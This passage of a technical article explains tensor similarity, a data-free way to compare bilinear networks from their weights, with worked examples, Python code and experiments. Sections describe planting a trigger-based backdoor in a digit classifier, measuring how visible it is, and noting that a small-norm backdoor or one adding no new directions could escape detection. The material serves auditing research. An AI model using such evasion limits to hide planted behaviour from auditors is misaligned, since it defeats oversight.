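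The choice of clean adapter matters at least as much. An earlier version of the same adapter is ideal. Two adapters with an overlap of 0.024, like those trained on different articles, have typical principal angles of about 81°, so a backdoor at 90° would hardly stand out. Principal angles also can't detect a backdoor that adds no new directions and only pairs the existing ones differently.

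## Comparing whole networks from their weights

All the weight scores so far compare one matrix, or one product of matrices, with another. But what a network computes depends on how its matrices combine, so even a complete list of matrix cosines can't determine whether two networks compute the same function. Each of the networks below has two inputs and two hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, one with weights from its row of L and the other from its row of R. D then weights the hidden units and adds them up.

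```
A:  L = |  10   1 |    R = |  1  0 |    D = | 1  −1 |    output:   x₁x₂
        |  10   0 |        |  1  0 |

B:  L = |  10  −1 |    R = |  1  0 |    D = | 1  −1 |    output:  −x₁x₂
        |  10   0 |        |  1  0 |

C:  L = | −10  −1 |    R = | −1  0 |    D = | 1  −1 |    output:   x₁x₂
        | −10   0 |        | −1  0 |
```

In network A, the first hidden unit computes (10x₁ + x₂)x₁ and the second computes 10x₁ × x₁. Subtracting the second from the first leaves x₁x₂.

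| Pair | Cosine of L | Cosine of R | Cosine of D | Functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | Opposite |
| A and C | −1 | −1 | 1 | Identical |

A and B share large weights that cancel in the output but dominate the cosine of L. A and C differ only by a symmetry, because flipping the signs of both factors doesn't change their product. Undoing symmetries before comparing would fix the score for A and C but not for A and B, whose weights are already aligned.

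Tensor similarity, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoids both errors by multiplying the weights out first. It applies to networks whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs, like these three, and is the cosine between the two polynomials' coefficients. It is −1 for A and B, and 1 for A and C.

### Bilinear layers

The example networks each consist of one bilinear layer, which computes D(Lx ⊙ Rx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, describe it as a gated layer without the nonlinear function. With l_h and r_h for row h of L and R, output k of the layer is:

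```
y_k = Σ_h D_kh (l_h·x)(r_h·x) = xᵀQ_k x,   where Q_k = Σ_h D_kh l_h r_hᵀ
```

Each output is therefore a quadratic function of the input, and entry (i, j) of Q_k is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. The matrices Q_k for all the outputs form a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units changes L, R and D but not Q_k, just as a change of basis inside an attention head does not change its OV matrix.

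A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, because it contains only products of pairs of inputs. Putting a constant 1 in front of the input adds the linear and constant terms. Each additional layer doubles the degree, so two layers give polynomials of degree 4 and three give degree 8.

### Symmetrising the coefficients

The coefficient matrix still contains a redundancy. The functions x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same, but a layer can store them as:

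```
| 0  1 |     | 0  0 |
| 0  0 |     | 1  0 |
```

The cosine between these matrices is 0, even though they represent the same function. They differ only because the order of the two factors determines where the coefficient goes. Averaging each matrix with its transpose turns both into the matrix with 1/2 in its two off-diagonal entries, so their cosine becomes 1.

This averaging never changes the function. It discards the antisymmetric part of Q, a matrix K with Kᵀ = −K. Since xᵀKx is a scalar, it equals its own transpose, which is −xᵀKx, so it must be 0. After symmetrisation, each quadratic function has exactly one coefficient matrix, so the cosine is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. The same holds for polynomials of degree n if one averages over all n! orders of the input slots.

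A symmetric matrix also has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which split the function into λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … Comparing these eigenvectors individually gives more detail than a single score. Pearce and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST several times and found that the leading eigenvector for a digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, depending on model size. The eigenvectors can be compared directly because they all use the same pixel coordinates.

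### What the score means for Gaussian inputs

The matrix cosine has a meaning for random inputs, and so does its counterpart for quadratic functions. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The expected value of xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ is then the number of ways to split the four indices into two pairs with equal members. Three splits are possible, so the expected product of two quadratic functions has three terms:

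```
E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = tr A tr B + tr(AᵀB) + tr(AB)
                = tr A tr B + 2 tr(A_sym B_sym)
```

The Gaussian version of tensor similarity is this expression for A and B, divided by the square roots of the same expression for A with itself and for B with itself. It equals the expected product of the two outputs, divided by the product of their root-mean-square sizes.

For x₁² and x₂², the matrices are diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1). The numerator is 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, and comparing each function with itself gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the score is 1/3. This matches the Gaussian moments, since x₁²x₂² averages 1 and x₁⁴ averages 3. The plain cosine of the symmetrised matrices is 0.

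The Gaussian version includes the product of tr A and tr B, which are the average outputs of the two functions. Removing this product leaves the covariance of the outputs. For one layer without biases and a single output, the plain score is therefore the correlation between the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, while the Gaussian score is their uncentred cosine. The Gaussian score can be very high for unrelated functions. For example, the sum of the squares of 100 inputs and the sum of the squares of 100 other inputs have a Gaussian score of 100/102, or 0.98, with no input in common.

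For higher degrees, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues count the pairings in the same way. For two polynomials of degree 4, for example, the result is 24 times their plain inner product, plus 72 times the inner product after summing out one pair of indices in each, plus 9 times the product of the numbers left after summing out both pairs. Subtracting the mean output therefore no longer makes the two versions agree in deeper networks.

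### The layer-by-layer calculation

Writing out the coefficients soon becomes impossible. A network with three bilinear layers and 128 inputs has 128⁸ coefficients per output, about 7 × 10¹⁶. The inner product of two such tensors needs only small matrices, because each layer's contribution depends on the layer below through a single Gram matrix:

1. Start with G equal to the identity matrix, since the two networks share their inputs.
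2. For the next layer, compute L_A G L_Bᵀ, R_A G R_Bᵀ, L_A G R_Bᵀ and R_A G L_Bᵀ.
3. Multiply the first two entry by entry, multiply the last two entry by entry, and average the results. Including both products is what symmetrises the layer.
4. Multiply by D_A on the left and D_Bᵀ on the right. The result is the new G, which holds the inner product between every output of A's layer and every output of B's.
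5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining layers, and take the trace of the final G.

For networks A and B above, the first pair of products gives 99 in one place and 100 in the other three, and the second pair gives 100 everywhere. Their average is:

```
|  99.5  100 |     with D = | 1  −1 | on both sides:
| 100    100 |     99.5 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −0.5
```

Comparing A or B with itself gives 0.5, so the score is −1. The large shared weights appear as the hundreds, and D cancels them. In Python:

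```python
import numpy as np

def tensor_gram(net_a, net_b, n_inputs):     # each net: a list of (L, R, D)
    G = np.eye(n_inputs)
    for (La, Ra, Da), (Lb, Rb, Db) in zip(net_a, net_b):
        same = (La @ G @ Lb.T) * (Ra @ G @ Rb.T)
        swapped = (La @ G @ Rb.T) * (Ra @ G @ Lb.T)
        G = Da @ ((same + swapped) / 2) @ Db.T
    return G

def tensor_similarity(a, b, n_inputs):
    ab, aa, bb = (np.trace(tensor_gram(p, q, n_inputs))
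                  for p, q in ((a, b), (a, a), (b, b)))
    return ab / (aa * bb) ** 0.5
```

The hidden layers of the two networks can have different widths, and their neurons can be in any order. Replacing the trace of each final G with one diagonal entry gives the score for a single output, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call a slice. Biases need an extra hidden unit that multiplies 1 by 1 to carry the constant to the next layer. Residual connections need units that multiply the constant by each coordinate.

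Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, had already used Gram matrices of this kind to compare a network with itself, to find which hidden directions matter for the whole function. In a classifier with three bilinear layers, they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy.

### Digits learned, forgotten and poisoned

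Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues first tried the score on a classifier with one bilinear layer, trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They began with the digits 0 to 4 and added the others one at a time. Later they removed the 9s from the training data, which made the network forget them, and then put them back. In a control stage, they continued training without changing the data.

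Tensor similarity clearly separated the training stages with 9s from those without. In the slice for the output "9", the network that had forgotten the digit resembled the networks never trained on it and was orthogonal to those trained on it. This makes sense because both kinds of training rewarded never answering 9. The matrix cosine and CKA on the outputs changed much less.

They also trained a second network from a different seed and computed how its coefficients changed when it learned the 9s. The first network's similarity to this change fell when the first network forgot the 9s and recovered when the 9s returned. I find this experiment the most useful because the similarity detects a learned skill across two seeds whose hidden units don't correspond.

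The backdoor test used the same kind of classifier. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues continued its training on data in which images with a black diamond in the top right corner carried the label 9. The attack then worked 96% of the time, while the network still classified 81% of clean test images correctly. To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

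| What they compared | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Matrix cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on poisoned images shows the attack best, but requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity can be computed without the trigger, and it shows the attack moderately better than the matrix cosine for the whole network and much better for the affected digit. An auditor wouldn't know which digit was affected, but could check all ten. The slice for 4 also changed, perhaps because a 4 looks like a 9.

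Using the score as a detector would also require a clean earlier checkpoint and a baseline for harmless fine-tuning, since any further training changes the coefficients. An attack with small coefficients could still escape detection. If a backdoor adds an orthogonal term with 1% of the norm of the original coefficients, the similarity is 0.99995. In a quadratic network, that term's effect grows with the square of the trigger's size, so a trigger ten times as strong as an ordinary input would make the effect as large as the normal output.

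### Arithmetic and text

The next network learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and find a general rule much later, a delay called grokking. Tensor similarity split the checkpoints into three groups: the start of training, memorisation and the final solution.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then trained a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters. Because softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to 1, isn't a polynomial, they replaced it with bilinear attention, in which each head computes two sets of raw attention scores and multiplies them entry by entry. Each layer is then a polynomial of degree 5, with two factors from each score and one from the value.

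One experiment compared 101 checkpoints from a training run of about 4 billion tokens. Tensor similarity divided training into distinct phases, while the matrix cosine and three comparisons of activations or outputs separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. A measure of how well the model had learned common short phrases continued to change through most of training, which makes it more plausible that the phases are real. But the experiment didn't identify what changed between them.

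One of the three comparisons that missed the phases used Gaussian inputs, so it should have agreed with tensor similarity if tensor similarity measures behaviour on Gaussian inputs. A likely reason it didn't is that the comparison of outputs was uncentred, so a large average output shared by all the checkpoints could have hidden their differences. The way the tensor score symmetrises deep networks could also contribute. The extra detail in the tensor score needs an explanation before one can call the score more accurate.

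### Data-free, but not assumption-free

Tensor similarity requires no data, but its link to behaviour assumes Gaussian inputs. Real inputs can be far from Gaussian, as in the modular addition task. The network receives each of the two numbers as a vector of 113 entries, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so only 12,769 inputs are possible. The product of two different entries in the same vector is always zero, so its coefficient never affects the answer. About half of the network's quadratic coefficients are of this kind, but tensor similarity still counts them.

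Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues defend scoring over all inputs because a mechanism such as the backdoor can stay hidden on the training distribution and show up only on other inputs. A score over all inputs has a chance of catching it, which is a good reason to use the score for auditing. For a language model, though, much of a measured difference may come from inputs that no text could produce.

Their main evidence that the assumption is harmless is the test described earlier, in which the score closely tracked actual outputs on eight of nine input distributions. But the networks in this test had one bilinear layer and no biases, so they gave the same output for x and −x. Their accuracy was only about 40% to 50% on six of the distributions. It exceeded 90% on the other three, but the score tracked outputs poorly on one of those. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the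 score tracks behaviour in networks that have learned their task.

An easy way to include some information about the data is to start the recursion with the second-moment matrix S of the real inputs instead of the identity, which gives each input direction its actual weight. This accounts only for the second moments of the data, but the expected product of two outputs depends on fourth moments for a quadratic function, and on moments up to order 2n for a network of degree n.

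### When a deep network's score is below 1

For a single bilinear layer, a score of 1 means that the functions are positive multiples of each other, and any lower score means that they aren't. Only the first half of this guarantee carries over to deeper networks. The recursion symmetrises each layer separately, because averaging over all orders of the inputs would require the full tensor. A small example shows what this misses:

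| Network | First layer | Second layer | Function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | y₁ = x₁x₂ | y₁ × y₁ | x₁²x₂² |
| Q | y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂² | y₁ × y₂ | x₁²x₂² |

P and Q compute the same function, but their tensor similarity is 0. After the first layer, the recursion compares x₁x₂ with x₁² and with x₂². The symmetrised matrix of x₁x₂ shares no nonzero position with either of the others, so G is zero and stays zero. Averaging over all 24 orders of the four input slots would make the similarity 1.

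A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute proportional functions, because the coefficients determine the function even when they contain redundancies. But a low score doesn't establish that two deep networks compute different functions, since they may build the same function from different intermediate steps.

How often trained networks do this is an open question, closely related to identifiability. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that raise each hidden neuron to a fixed power. Reordering the neurons, or rescaling one and compensating afterwards, never changes the network's function. If no other change to the parameters preserves the function, the network is identifiable, and any network with the same design and function would always score 1 against it. Because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, a bilinear layer is also a layer of squares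 with twice as many hidden units.

*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) fully characterises which parameters give the same function when the degree of the activation function increases from layer to layer. It also shows that a conjecture about polynomials, if true, would answer the same question for deep networks with generic polynomial activations. Bilinear networks use the square in every layer, so neither result covers them directly.

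Checkpoints from one training run probably build their functions in similar ways, so this problem is less likely to affect the experiments above than a comparison of separately trained deep networks. When such a comparison gives a low score, one can feed both networks the same random Gaussian inputs and compute the cosine of their centred outputs. If the cosine is close to 1, the low score reflects differences in how the networks build their functions more than differences in the functions themselves.

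### How well multiplicative networks perform

Tensor similarity doesn't apply to ordinary transformers, because softmax and functions such as GELU aren't polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation, but argue that multiplicative networks may be able to compete with standard ones, and would be useful as test beds for interpretability even if they couldn't.

There is good evidence for replacing the feed-forward layers with bilinear ones. Pearce and colleagues trained language models of about 30 million parameters and found that bilinear layers needed about 6% more data than SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current models, to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the losses were practically the same, at 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually removing the nonlinear function from its gates during 400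 million tokens of further training. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained further without the change.

Replacing softmax attention hurts performance more. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters to the same loss. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data than the standard one and had about 10% more parameters. Smaller models with the same changes did much worse. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

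In image recognition, accuracy depends on the design. Dooms and colleagues' networks, which had one to four bilinear layers, were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate on SVHN than ReLU networks of the same depth. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, did better with deeper and narrower networks. Their convolutional model with 26 million parameters reached 83.9% on ImageNet, compared with 83.0% for a standard model of similar size, but needed about a fifth more computation than the standard model.

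Most of these strong results come from models that aren't entirely polynomial. Pearce and colleagues' language models keep softmax attention. Riggs normalises the queries and keys, and Wang and colleagues keep layer normalisation and divide attention weights by their sum. Tensor similarity isn't exact for networks that divide by a quantity that depends on the input. Dooms and colleagues avoid this by dividing by an average that they can fold into the weights after training, but their networks are small. The evidence supports most of the components separately, but doesn't yet include a large, competitive model made only of them.

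Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, report that gated layers with a nonlinear function remain the default in deployed models. Using tensor similarity therefore usually means training a network for the purpose, or converting an existing one and accepting some loss in performance.

### Predicting similarity for ordinary networks

For networks with standard nonlinear functions, one can train another network to estimate similarity from the weights. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, represent the computation leading to a chosen layer as a graph with the trained weights on its edges. Reordering neurons changes only the labels of the graph's nodes. For attention heads, they use the QK and OV matrices.

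One method measures CKA and other activation scores between layers of many trained models, then trains a graph network to predict these scores from pairs of graphs. The graph network can then estimate the similarity of layers in new models without running them. Its predictions also helped choose good places to stitch two models together, although it was not trained on stitching results.

This method estimates the similarity of activations, so it doesn't test whether two networks compute the same function. It also depends on data indirectly, because the training scores come from one fixed set of reference inputs. Unlike tensor similarity, it doesn't guarantee that a perfect score means a perfect match. Its most natural use is to search a large collection of models for promising pairs of layers, which a researcher can then compare directly.
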